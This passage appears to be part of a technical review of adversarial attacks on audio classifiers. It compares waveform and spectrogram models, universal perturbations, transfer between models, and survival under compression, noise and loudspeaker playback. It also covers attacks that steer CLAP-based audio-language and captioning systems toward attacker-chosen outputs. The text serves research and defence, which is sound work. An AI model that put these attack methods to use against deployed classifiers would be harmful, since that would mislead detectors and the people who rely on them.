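With Wang and colleagues' PCEN settings ($\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 0.98$, $\delta = 2$, $r = 0.5$) and a steady background, the example perturbation changes the quiet bin about 15 times as much as the loud one, instead of 700 times. That suggests PCEN could make attacks harder, but they tested it on distant and noisy speech, not on adversarial examples. *LEAF* (2021), which presents a front end with learned filters, reports that both learned filters and PCEN improve accuracy on speech with added Gaussian noise, but random noise is a poor guide to attacks that follow the gradient.

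Since the front end both removes and magnifies perturbations, its net effect on robustness has to come from experiments.

### Twelve deepfake detectors

Uddin and colleagues attacked six detectors that take raw audio and six that take spectrograms, using five datasets of genuine and synthetic speech. This table gives the average AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Attack | Raw-audio detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
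|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Which type of detector is harder to fool appears to depend on the attack. Raw-audio detectors did far worse than spectrogram detectors under PGD but better under Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. They also started from a lower AUC, so their AUC fell much less than that of the spectrogram detectors under those two attacks.

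The spectrogram results contain patterns that separate measurements could not plausibly produce. On the ASVspoof 2024 dataset, each of the six spectrogram detectors has exactly the same AUC under all four attacks. CQTNet's AUC equals the average of the other five in all 20 combinations of attack and dataset, probably because someone entered averages in place of its results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that either kind of input makes a model harder to fool. The raw-audio results do not have these patterns, and they at least suggest that taking waveforms as input does not protect a model against PGD.

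### One perturbation against five waveform networks

Abdoli and colleagues attacked only waveform networks, so their results can't show whether waveform models are harder to fool than spectrogram models, but they do show how much waveform models differ from each other. For each network, they looked for a universal perturbation $v$, which an attacker can prepare in advance and add to future sounds.

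Their penalty method extends the Carlini-Wagner attack to many recordings. For an untargeted attack, it minimises

$$20\log_{10}\text{RMS}(v) + c \cdot \max\Big(Z_y(x_i + v) - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x_i + v),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

over a set of recordings $x_i$ with labels $y$. The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, and the second is the Carlini-Wagner margin. Abdoli and colleagues used 1,000 training clips from UrbanSound8K and updated $v$ with gradients from batches of 100. They stopped when $v$ fooled the network on 90% of the training clips or after 100 iterations, then tested it on 874 other clips.

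The five networks start with different filters. The "random" network learns its first filters from scratch. The Gammatone network has 64 fixed filters modelled on human hearing. SincNet uses 80 band-pass filters and learns only where each band begins and ends. The other two are hybrids that turn the filtered waveform into a two-dimensional array, much like a spectrogram, and process it with two-dimensional convolutions. EnvNet-v2 learns its filters from scratch, and SincNet+VGG19 uses sinc filters.

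| Network | Untargeted success | SNR | Targeted success | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters | 87.6% | 20.4 dB | 85.4% | 23.5 dB |
| Gammatone filters | 85.8% | 20.6 dB | 88.8% | 22.8 dB |
| SincNet | 91.9% | 30.0 dB | 97.1% | 30.4 dB |
| EnvNet-v2 (hybrid) | 83.1% | 18.7 dB | 87.7% | 21.8 dB |
| SincNet+VGG19 (hybrid) | 86.5% | 23.6 dB | 89.8% | 26.7 dB |

SincNet was the easiest to fool, by both success rate and perturbation size. The untargeted perturbation for EnvNet-v2 was 11.2 dB larger than SincNet's, or 3.6 times the amplitude, and still succeeded less often. This gap between two waveform networks is about as wide as the 10 dB gap between dense-mel and dense-wav under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Waveform input therefore does not guarantee any particular level of robustness.

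The filters probably do not explain SincNet's weakness by themselves. SincNet+VGG19 also has sinc filters, but its untargeted perturbation was twice as large. The two networks differ much more in their later layers. SincNet does little pooling, and based on the published layer sizes, its fully connected layers take about 338,000 inputs, compared with 1,280 in the network with random filters. Many small changes could reach those layers and add up. Abdoli and colleagues did not test this explanation.

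The random and Gammatone networks are a closer comparison because they share most of their design. Under the penalty method, their results were almost the same. With an older method, which builds up a universal perturbation from one recording at a time, the untargeted success rate was 41.2% on the random network and 73.7% on the Gammatone. The older method had fooled the random network on 91.1% of the training clips, so its perturbation worked much better on the recordings used to make it than on others. Using only this method would have led to the wrong conclusion that random filters give much better protection.

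The SNRs in this study are probably too high to compare with those in other studies. Abdoli and colleagues required all audio values to lie between 0 and 1. If they shifted ordinary audio into that range, silence would be near 0.5, and the SNR formula would count this constant as part of the sound. A recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 would have an amplitude of 0.05 after scaling, but the formula would use about 0.5, so a perturbation as strong as the sound would appear to have an SNR of 20 dB. Their published examples fit this explanation. The perturbation for SincNet+VGG19 had an SNR between 23.1 and 24.6 dB on recordings of an engine, a car horn, an air conditioner, a siren and a drill, although such recordings normally differ much more in loudness. The error would raise all five networks' SNRs by similar amounts, so it should not affect their order.

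### Success, size and the margin

Abdoli and colleagues also varied the margin $\kappa$ on EnvNet-v2 and the Gammatone network. Raising $\kappa$ increased the success rate and lowered the SNR. A wider margin raises the network's confidence in the wrong label. It also helps a universal perturbation work on new clips, because one that only just fools the network on the training clips will often fail on clips that differ from them. A larger $\kappa$ raised the perturbation's peak level more in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones.

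The main experiments used a $\kappa$ of 40 for untargeted attacks and 10 for targeted ones. This difference may be why the targeted attacks have higher SNRs on every network, although making a network output one chosen class is normally harder.

With a $\kappa$ of 90, untargeted perturbations that were each computed from a single recording fooled the Gammatone network on the test set with an average success rate of 69.8%, at an SNR of 18.5 dB. The rate ranged from 56.1% when the recording was an idling engine to 79.6% when it was a jackhammer.

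In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found SincNet easy to fool, this time on a different task. They trained a network to produce 200-millisecond perturbations, which they repeated to cover a whole sentence. SincNet then misidentified the speaker in 97.0% of TIMIT sentences at an SNR of 49.9 dB, and in 96.3% of LibriSpeech sentences at 31.2 dB. Fooling it at a similar rate thus took perturbations about nine times larger on LibriSpeech. On TIMIT, even random noise caused many errors, and above 52 dB it could cause more than the longest perturbations they tried (600 milliseconds). Their printed SNR formula would give half the usual number of decibels, but it is probably a misprint, because doubling the reported values would make the noise too quiet to fit their description of it as noticeable.

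### Perturbed spectrograms turned back into sound

In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) trained two networks on the same 1,000 music clips from ten genres. One was a two-dimensional convolutional network that took spectrograms, and the other was a one-dimensional network with Gammatone filters that took waveforms. The researchers perturbed the spectrograms to fool the two-dimensional network, rebuilt audio from them and fed the audio to the waveform network.

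In the paper's summary, accuracy falls from 81.87% to 12.09% for the spectrogram network and from 78.29% to 27.91% for the waveform network. Guessing would give 10%. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because the 12.09% is for BIM on mel spectrograms and the 27.91% is for audio rebuilt after FGSM on Fourier spectrograms. The table below compares the networks under the same attack and spectrogram type. In the table, each clip's label is the majority vote of its 21 overlapping segments, while the summary adds up the segments' scores, so the waveform results differ slightly.

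| Spectrogram | Attack | Spectrogram network's accuracy | Waveform network's accuracy on rebuilt audio | SNR of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | None | 75.8% | 78.5% | – |
| Fourier | FGSM | 17.4% | 28.0% | 14.6 dB |
| Fourier | BIM | 11.6% | 33.9% | 20.2 dB |
| Mel | None | 81.9% | not tested | – |
| Mel | FGSM | 19.3% | not tested | 42.7 dB |
| Mel | BIM | 12.1% | not tested | 44.2 dB |

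Rebuilding the audio from spectrograms does not by itself explain any of the waveform network's loss of accuracy. The network scored 77.99% on the original audio and 78.29% on clean audio rebuilt from spectrograms, according to the results, although the summary gives 78.29% as the accuracy on the original audio. Koerich and colleagues rebuilt the sound using each recording's saved phase, so the rebuilt clean audio matched the original at an SNR above 90 dB.

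For mel spectrograms, the software had to estimate the phase, and the rebuilt clean audio had an SNR of only 8.7 dB relative to the original. Koerich and colleagues therefore did not test audio rebuilt from mel spectrograms on the waveform network. The SNRs above 40 dB for mel spectrograms compare the perturbed sound with this noisy reconstruction, so they do not show that the final audio was close to the original.

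The waveform network kept more of its accuracy, but this is not good evidence that it was more robust, because the attacks used only the spectrogram network's gradients. An attack using the waveform network's own gradients would probably have done more damage with a smaller perturbation. There was no white noise test at the same SNR, so ordinary noise at 14.6 dB might account for some of the errors. Four listeners heard a difference between the original and altered versions of every pair, and most described it as slight background noise.

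Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked waveform networks directly in their 2022 study. They found that multiplying an adversarial waveform by a small random number restored the correct label, whereas their adversarial spectrograms remained adversarial after further changes. The fragility of the adversarial waveforms does not make the networks robust. Rescaling changes the sound and the perturbation in the same proportion, so the SNR stays the same. The attack had most likely stopped very close to the decision boundary, in which case examples with a wider margin might still have fooled the networks after rescaling.

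### Where a defence works

The choice between waveform and spectrogram also matters for defences. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) tests purification, in which a generative model tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Against attacks limited by L2 norm, accuracy was 49% when the model cleaned the spectrogram, about 35 points lower than when it cleaned the waveform. The paper suggests that the spectrogram keeps too little information for a good repair. However, cleaning the spectrogram gave better accuracy on unattacked audio. This comparison is between places to apply the defence, so it gives little evidence about which classifier is easier to fool without it.

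Randomised smoothing adds noise to the waveform or spectrogram and guarantees that no perturbation of that representation below a certain L2 norm can change the label. Park and colleagues added noise to the waveform, to the log-mel spectrogram, or to the waveform before a further step such as clipping. All three versions used the same type of log-mel network, so the study compares guarantees rather than waveform and spectrogram models.

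| Where the noise goes | Noise σ | Certified, Speech Commands | Certified, ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.02 | 92.1% | 65.5% |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0.02 | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Waveform | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 68.7% |
| Waveform, then clipping to ±1 | 0.0025 | 80.1% | 53.7% |

Clipping considerably reduced the number of certified recordings. Park and colleagues stress that clipping changes the perturbation that reaches the network. The norm of that perturbation became 231 to 272 times that of the noise. Most of this change must come from clipping the recordings themselves, because the published radii and SNRs imply that every recording had an RMS amplitude of 1, so many samples were already outside the range from −1 to 1. The network had to classify heavily distorted sound, which probably explains the drop better than any effect of the noise.

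On environmental sounds, smoothing the log-mel spectrogram appears to work 2.9 points better than smoothing the waveform, but the waveform result has a standard deviation of 2.95 points, so the difference may be chance. The two guarantees also cover different kinds of change. With a noise level of 0.02, neither radius can exceed about 0.064, but the waveform radius limits the change in air pressure, while the spectrogram radius limits the total change in log energy over roughly 32,000 bins.

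In a quiet passage, a small change to the audio can exceed a log-mel guarantee of that size. If the features are plain natural logarithms, raising a single bin's amplitude by 3.3% reaches the limit. In the quiet bin from the earlier example, a tone with an amplitude of 0.0000033 would be enough.

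## Do the perturbations still work on another model or on altered audio?

An attacker who cannot read a classifier's weights can compute a perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. The altered sound may also go through compression, resampling or a loudspeaker before it reaches the classifier. The perturbations in the five-model study fooled almost every model they were made for but mostly failed in both of these situations. Later attacks with larger perturbations have done considerably better.

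### From one model to the other four

In 2019 Subramanian and colleagues ran each model's DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples on the other four models. Two attacks on each of 246 recordings gave 492 examples per model. This table shows how many of them changed the label, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tested on | Made for VGG13 | Made for CRNN | Made for GCNN | Made for dense-mel | Made for dense-wav |
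|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | – | 28 | 49 | 5 | 15 |
| CRNN | 29 | – | 33 | 4 | 10 |
| GCNN | 31 | 24 | – | 8 | 14 |
| dense-mel | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 3 |
| dense-wav | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Examples made for VGG13 fooled CRNN 5.9% of the time and GCNN 6.3% of the time. They fooled dense-mel once and never fooled dense-wav. Across all pairs of models, 2.6% of attempts succeeded.

The only example that fooled dense-wav came from dense-mel, the other DenseNet, but one success in 492 is too little to support Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that similar architectures help transfer. Examples made for dense-wav fooled VGG13, CRNN and GCNN 39 times in total, while those made for dense-mel did so only 17 times, even though dense-mel takes log-mel spectrograms as those three models do and dense-wav does not. Dense-wav's perturbations were three to five times larger, which probably mattered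 more than the type of input.

In 2020 Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test with larger perturbations. They took the 1,479 successful examples from the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG13, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, and ran them on the other models. They left out recordings that the new model had already misclassified. The last column below shows how often the chosen label would appear by chance if every changed label fell at random on one of the 40 wrong classes.

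| Tested on | Recordings | Label changed | Changed to the chosen label | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 1,252 | 41.4% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GCNN | 1,253 | 43.9% | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| dense-mel | 1,335 | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| dense-wav | 1,241 | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On CRNN and GCNN, more than half of the changed labels were the attacker's chosen labels, so these models must respond to the perturbation much as VGG13 does. On the DenseNets, the chosen label appeared about as often as chance predicts, so the perturbations may have acted simply as noise. In the team's other 2019 paper, white noise alone changed an average of 2.1% of clean labels across the five models at 40 dB and 13.3% at 20 dB, so a few per cent at 29 dB would be unsurprising. The 2020 experiment had no white noise control.

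### Why more examples transferred in 2020

The examples made for VGG13 had an average SNR of about 52 dB in 2019 and 29 dB in 2020, so the later perturbations were about 15 times larger in amplitude. VGG13 also gave the wrong labels higher probabilities in 2020. The attack then normally continued until the chosen label reached a probability of 0.95, while in 2019 the wrong label averaged 0.22 after DeepFool and 0.59 after Carlini-Wagner. The attack also changed from untargeted to targeted, so comparing the two experiments cannot show how much each of these three changes contributed.

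In the 2020 experiment, perturbation size had a small effect on whether examples fooled CRNN. Those that did had an average SNR of 28.3 dB, and those that failed had 29.7 dB. This gap is a factor of only 1.2 in amplitude, but it is probably real, because each group has over 500 recordings and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 dB. Subramanian and colleagues dismissed the gap because SNRs varied between recordings with a standard deviation of about 6 dB.

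Transfer depended more clearly on how confident the new model had been about the clean recording. CRNN's average probability for the true label was 0.59 on recordings where the attack transferred and 0.74 where it failed. For dense-wav, the averages were 0.57 and 0.90. The paper calls this a positive correlation between probability and transfer, but the correlation is negative, since attacks transferred more easily to recordings the model had been less sure about. One would expect plain noise to change the model's answer more easily on those recordings too.

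Other work partly supports the importance of perturbation size. Schwarzer and colleagues found that perturbations kept below masking limits did not transfer between speech denoisers, or even between three trained versions of the same one. They contrast this with earlier research in which audible perturbations did transfer. Koerich and colleagues fooled a waveform network with rebuilt spectrograms whose perturbations were also large, at 15 to 20 dB.

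Even a large perturbation may not transfer to another model. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos, using one audio perturbation per model, shared across videos. The perturbation for VideoLLAMA2 was stronger than the original recordings, yet it changed only 4.6% and 3.6% of two other models' correct answers. This is a weak test of transfer, because the perturbation changed only 10.3% of VideoLLAMA2's own answers, and all three models still had access to the video. A far more effective attack in the same paper succeeded 96% of the time on VideoLLAMA2, but the paper does not report how often it changed the other models' answers.

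### Shared preprocessing or shared layers?

The same 2020 examples worked on CRNN and GCNN but not on dense-mel, and perturbation size cannot explain the difference. Subramanian and colleagues attribute it to the input. VGG13, CRNN and GCNN compute identical log-mel spectrograms, while dense-mel uses a hop of 128 samples instead of 512. However, the first three networks also share most of their layers, and one team trained all three with the same method. Retraining dense-mel with a hop of 512 would help separate these explanations, but the team does not report trying it.

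In a controlled speech experiment, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* shows that even models trained in the same way can classify the same adversarial example differently. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained five copies of a small network to recognise the spoken digits one to nine, using the same architecture, data and settings. They made targeted adversarial examples with a confidence above 0.99 and no fixed limit on perturbation size, and tested each on the other four copies. Then they changed one part of the system at a time, training five new copies after each change.

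| Version | Chosen label transferred |
|---|---|
| Original: MFCC features, recurrent layer, one character per frame | 42% |
| Learned layers in place of the MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |

Even when the models shared everything, the transfer rate was only 42%, so a common front end and architecture are not enough for reliable transfer. The recurrent layer hindered transfer considerably. In the sound event experiments, examples from VGG13 fooled CRNN almost as often as they fooled GCNN, perhaps because CRNN's recurrent layer reads only four steps. The last row is the closest to sound event classification, where a model gives one label per clip. It suggests that confident examples could transfer very well between near-identical sound classifiers, though classifying nine spoken digits is much simpler than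 classifying 41 kinds of sound.

The lower transfer rate with MFCCs fits a result from Esmaeilpour and colleagues on environmental sound. Their adversarial examples transferred least between networks trained on MFCCs and more between networks trained on Fourier or wavelet spectrograms. The choice of front end can therefore affect transfer even when both models use the same one.

### Distillation and normalisation

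Subramanian and colleagues also tried to make VGG13 a better substitute for the other models through knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities instead of the annotators' labels. If VGG13 learned dense-mel's weaknesses this way, adversarial examples made against VGG13 should transfer to dense-mel more often.

The transfer rate to dense-mel rose only slightly, from 8.9% to 12.2%, and the chosen label still appeared in only 0.5% of cases. Distillation from CRNN did not change the transfer rate to CRNN, which stayed at 41.4%. In both versions, the share of examples that CRNN assigned the chosen label fell from 23.6% to 9.2%. Distillation may not have caused that fall, because the team also stopped using mixup when they trained the distilled networks.

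The paper cites larger gains for particular sounds as evidence that VGG13 had learned some of dense-mel's features. Transfer to dense-mel rose from 34% to 57% for flute, which fits a change from 18 to 30 of 53 recordings. It rose from 41% to 44% for electric piano, which fits one extra recording out of 32. Flute is one of the best results among 41 classes, so part of its gain could be luck.

Training VGG13 without z-score normalisation reduced transfer only slightly, from 41.4% to 38.9% on CRNN and from 43.9% to 41.9% on GCNN. This normalisation subtracts the training set's average from the input and divides by its standard deviation. The weights in a network's first layer can largely compensate for a fixed shift and rescaling, so VGG13 probably learned similar features either way.

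Whether a perturbation transfers may depend less on how similar the models are than on how well the perturbation withstands small changes. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues this, citing an attack on speech recognition that transferred to a commercial system after the attack's developers had made it robust to random noise. A perturbation that works only at one exact point will tend to fail both on a new model and on a slightly altered recording.

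### Compression, resampling, noise and reverberation

In their 2019 follow-up, Subramanian and colleagues took the roughly 4,000 successful examples from the first study and altered them in ways that imitate playing a file and recording it on a phone. They simulated reverberation with the measured response of a large hall. For each altered example, they checked whether the model still gave the adversarial label, returned to the true label or gave a third label. They also altered the clean recordings to measure how much each change harms classification without an attack.

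| Alteration | Clean labels lost | True label restored | Adversarial label kept | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbps | 0% | 8.3% | 91.6% | 0.2% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 0.1% | 15.7% | 83.7% | 0.6% |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 6.0% | 50.2% | 45.0% | 4.8% |
| White noise, 60 dB | 0.2% | 17.6% | 81.0% | 1.4% |
| White noise, 40 dB | 2.1% | 63.7% | 31.7% | 4.6% |
| White noise, 20 dB | 13.3% | 73.7% | 3.4% | 22.9% |
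| Resampling to 20 kHz | 8.1% | 44.9% | 47.9% | 7.2% |
| Resampling to 16 kHz | 14.2% | 47.9% | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 44.6% | 41.7% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Hall reverberation | 17.2% | 67.1% | 4.1% | 28.8% |

White noise at 20 dB restored the most labels, 73.72%, but noise at 40 dB is arguably the better defence. It restored 63.7%, and the models lost only 2.1% of their clean labels, compared with 13.3% at 20 dB. Resampling to 8 kHz is a poor choice because it removes everything above 4 kHz, and the models lost almost half of their clean labels.

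Noise at 20 dB restored the true label in 97.86% of cases for dense-mel, but only 65.92% for CRNN and 58.74% for VGG13. (The percentages for VGG13's three outcomes add up to 102%, so one of them must be slightly wrong.) For VGG13, noise removed the adversarial label almost every time but often produced a third label, so the noise itself was probably causing errors. This is hard to confirm because the follow-up reports how much noise harms classification of clean recordings only as an average over the models. On VGG13, neither noise nor reverberation restored the true label for any gunshot, a sound that surveillance systems are meant to detect.

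Resampling to 20 kHz restored 97.6% of dense-wav's labels, 72.4% of dense-mel's and, judging from the overall average, roughly 18% of the other three models' labels. Resampling to 20 kHz removes frequencies above 10 kHz, so many of dense-wav's perturbations must have depended on that range, where a mel spectrogram has only a few wide bands. Subramanian and colleagues instead attribute the gap between the DenseNets to the loss of frequencies above 20 kHz, but audio with 32,000 samples per second contains nothing above 16 kHz.

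### Why a confident example can be fragile

An adversarial example's distance from the decision boundary depends on both the wrong label's probability and how steeply the logits change, so a high probability alone does not show how far away the boundary is. Suppose the wrong label's logit is 5 above the next highest and the other labels are negligible, which gives a probability of 0.99. If that gap shrinks by 50 per unit of distance, the boundary is 0.1 away. An example with a gap of 0.5 that shrinks by 5 per unit is just as far from the boundary, with a probability of only 0.62.

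The follow-up's results fit this explanation.

| Attack | Wrong label's probability | SNR | Kept the wrong label, noise at 40 dB | Kept the wrong label, noise at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.35 | 50 dB | 16.1% | 4.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 0.71 | 51.3 dB | 43.8% | 5.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 0.97 | 50.5 dB | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| L-BFGS | 0.98 | 56.3 dB | 32.3% | 0.4% |

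DeepFool's low-confidence examples failed most often under weak noise, so confidence gives some protection. But the L-BFGS examples had the highest confidence, and almost none of them still worked at 20 dB. The targeted attacks used recordings of only six instruments, so the choice of recordings may account for some of the differences.

Random noise is a very inefficient way to push a classifier in a given direction, but it returned 64% of the examples to the true label at 40 dB and 74% at 20 dB. If the decision boundary were flat, no more than about half would have returned, because the noise would push about as many examples further into the wrong class as back out of it. The higher shares suggest that the wrong label often occupied a thin region surrounded by the true one.

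Noise can also mask the perturbation. *WaveGuard* attributes this defence to the transformation adding its own change, which dominates the adversarial one. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB has about 32 times the amplitude of a perturbation at 50 dB. The logarithm in a log-mel front end makes the effect stronger in quiet passages. In the earlier example of a faint tone with an amplitude of 0.0001, an equal perturbation raises the log energy by 1.39. If that bin also contains noise with an amplitude of 0.001, the same perturbation changes the log energy by only about 0.2.

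None of the attacks in the follow-up was designed to survive these alterations. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) found that simple transformations protect audio classifiers better than they protect speech recognisers, but an attacker who accounts for the defence can still succeed.

Larger perturbations can survive even without such planning. Su and colleagues attacked sound event detectors at SNRs of about 20 dB for a CRNN and 14 dB for a transformer, then tried several defences. Gaussian noise lowered the success rate only from 81.8% to 80.3% on the CRNN and from 91.8% to 80.9% on the transformer. Judging by the SNRs before and after it was added, this noise was at roughly 17 dB, a little stronger than the noise that removed nearly every adversarial label in 2019. Downsampling worked better, cutting success to 72.0% on the CRNN and 50.9% on the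 transformer. The contrast with the 2019 result is very large, although these rates count frames of a detector's output rather than whole clips.

### Attacks through a shared component

In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) tested both whether perturbations transfer to another model and whether they survive changes to the audio. They attacked systems that depend on CLAP, a family of models trained to give a recording and its text description similar numerical representations. Developers often download a public CLAP model and build it into a larger system. The attacker can examine the public models but never runs the final system or sees its output.

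The study compares two kinds of attack. One adds a small perturbation to an existing recording, with an average SNR of about 32 dB on ESC-50 and 28 dB on UrbanSound8K. The other replaces the recording with newly generated audio of the same kind of sound, such as a different gunshot, that CLAP misclassifies. This new audio is not a modified version of the original, so it has no SNR and falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation.

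In these ESC-50 results, "wrong" is the share of previously correct labels that changed, and "chosen" is the share of all attacks that produced the label the attacker wanted.

| System | Link to the public models | Perturbation: wrong | Perturbation: chosen | Generated: wrong | Generated: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four public CLAP models | Attacked directly | 96–98% | 82–91% | 96–100% | 77–92% |
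| Audio Flamingo 1 | Contains one unchanged | 71.2% | 26.5% | 88.0% | 45.4% |
| Pengi | Contains a retrained CLAP encoder | 49.8% | 14.3% | 86.2% | 31.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Trained its own | 18.3% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 8.2% |

For ordinary perturbations, transfer weakened as the link to the attacked models became more distant. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which transfer was common between closely related networks and rare between others. The new finding is that systems built by different groups for different tasks can be closely related, even when they look different, because they contain the same public component. Training that component further gave little protection. After 20 passes through another dataset, the generated attack still produced the chosen label 82.1% of the time on one CLAP model, down from 86.4%.

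The generated audio transferred to Audio Flamingo 2 far more often than the perturbations did, but its 69.2% success rate counts only sounds the model had recognised. Without an attack, the model recognised only 18% of generated sounds, compared with 49% of real recordings. Torp and colleagues used two other audio models, not human listeners, to check that each generated clip still belonged to its original class, so some clips may be poor examples of that class. The evidence that the attack itself steers the output is stronger, since generated audio without the attack produced the chosen label at most 1.6% of the time on ESC-50.

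The attacks also changed the output of captioning systems. One system described an attacked recording of splashing water and speech as "A gun is fired several times."

Both attacks survived some processing, but the generated audio survived much more. After resampling to 8 kHz, it still produced the chosen label about 74% of the time on one of the attacked CLAP models, and it remained effective under noise at 20 dB and heavy MP3 compression. This is probably because its misleading features are part of the sound itself, at full volume, whereas a perturbation at 50 dB is faint enough for noise to cover. The fragility that Subramanian and colleagues measured in 2019 therefore applies to very small perturbations made without regard to later processing, and adding noise or compressing the input is not a dependable defence against other attacks.

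Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018 that their adversarial speech stopped working when played aloud, but they expected later research to overcome this. Torp and colleagues played their audio through a desktop loudspeaker on a noisy street and in a parked car, and recorded it from 46 centimetres away. With a phone's built-in microphone, the generated audio made Audio Flamingo 2 output the chosen label in 18% to 19% of cases, compared with 1% to 12% for perturbations. The 18% to 19% range appears to cover both datasets. If so, the generated audio's success rate on ESC-50 more than doubled after playback, from 8.2%. Torp and colleagues do not explain the increase, which could be due to a different selection of clips. Recordings from such a short distance also don't show how well either attack would work across a room.

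## Does the architecture cause the differences, or does the test?

A network can look robust because the attack is poorly suited to it. In an early comparison of two image networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got opposite rankings from two attacks. DeepFool needed perturbations 1.4 times as large to fool CaffeNet as to fool GoogLeNet, but with FGSM, GoogLeNet required the larger perturbations, by a factor of 1.3. DeepFool's ranking is more believable because its perturbations were 13 to 25 times smaller than FGSM's.

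### The margin and its gradient

For a recording with label $y$, let the margin $g$ be the gap between that label's logit and the highest other logit:

$$g(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x)$$

The label changes once $g$ falls below zero. For a small perturbation $r$, the margin is approximately $g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot r$. As with the linear classifier earlier, the shortest way to bring it to zero is directly against the gradient, which takes a perturbation with a length of about

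$$\|r\|_2 \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}$$

DeepFool recomputes this first-order estimate of the distance at every step. A model can be hard to fool because its margins are wide or because they shrink slowly as the input changes.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number makes a network more confident but no harder to fool. In the earlier example, cello, violin and siren had logits of 4, 3 and 0, and cello had a probability of 0.72. Multiplying by 5 gives logits of 20, 15 and 0 and raises cello's probability to 0.993. The margin grows from 1 to 5, but its gradient also becomes five times longer. If the gradient's length grows from 10 to 50, for example, the estimated distance stays at 0.1. The true distance doesn't change either, because the rescaled network gives every recording the same label as before.

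Defensive distillation did much the same thing by accident. This defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. The network learns to compensate with much larger logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of the logits on handwritten digits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. A standard attack that changes a few pixels reached its target on only 0.45% of the images. Carlini and Wagner put the division back while computing the attack and made two smaller changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of the images, changing about 36 pixels in each. On a network without the defence, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45.

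### Does vulnerability grow with the number of inputs?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that vulnerability depends mainly on the number of inputs, $d$, so architecture should hardly matter.

Their reasoning starts with one unit that adds up $d$ weighted inputs. Developers usually start training with random weights whose typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the output from growing with the number of inputs. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction then changes the output by about

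$$\epsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they held the average weight fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for untrained networks with almost any arrangement of convolutional and fully connected layers. In these networks, the L2 norm of each logit's gradient does not depend on $d$.

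For audio, this means that if the margin stays about the same when a recording gets more samples, the L2 distance to the boundary does too. Four times as many samples at the same loudness double the recording's L2 norm, so the perturbation is half as large relative to the recording and the SNR is 6 dB higher.

The team tested the rule on trained networks by enlarging images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256. They copied neighbouring pixels, so the larger images contained no new information. Vulnerability to PGD grew with the square root of the number of pixels, while accuracy stayed the same. Strong enough adversarial training removed the effect.

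The proof covers only untrained networks with ReLU activations. It does not cover residual connections, although the team expects the same principles to apply. It also leaves out the multiplications in gates and attention layers and the reuse of weights in recurrent layers. Even within the proof's scope, architecture has some effect, since average pooling makes the gradients smaller. All the experiments used images.

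A log-mel front end makes the rule harder to apply because it is a fixed calculation that includes a logarithm, not a layer of random weights. Dense-wav takes 64,000 numbers for two seconds of sound, while dense-mel's first trained layers take about 32,000. Based on these counts, perturbations on dense-wav should be 3 dB smaller than on dense-mel, but they were at least 10 dB larger.

The rule fits dense-mel and VGG13 somewhat better. Dense-mel's hop is a quarter of VGG13's, so each audio sample affects about four times as many frames, much as each original pixel fills several pixels of an enlarged image. Under the rule, dense-mel's perturbations should be 6 dB smaller than VGG13's, and they were 3 to 4 dB smaller. This could be a coincidence, because the two networks differ in many other ways. Retraining one network at several hop sizes would be a simple test.

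### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Gradient masking makes a model appear more robust in a test than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can cause it. Operations such as rounding, or numerical errors, can make the gradient wrong or missing. Random changes to the input or network make each computed gradient unreliable. Very long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on these effects. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

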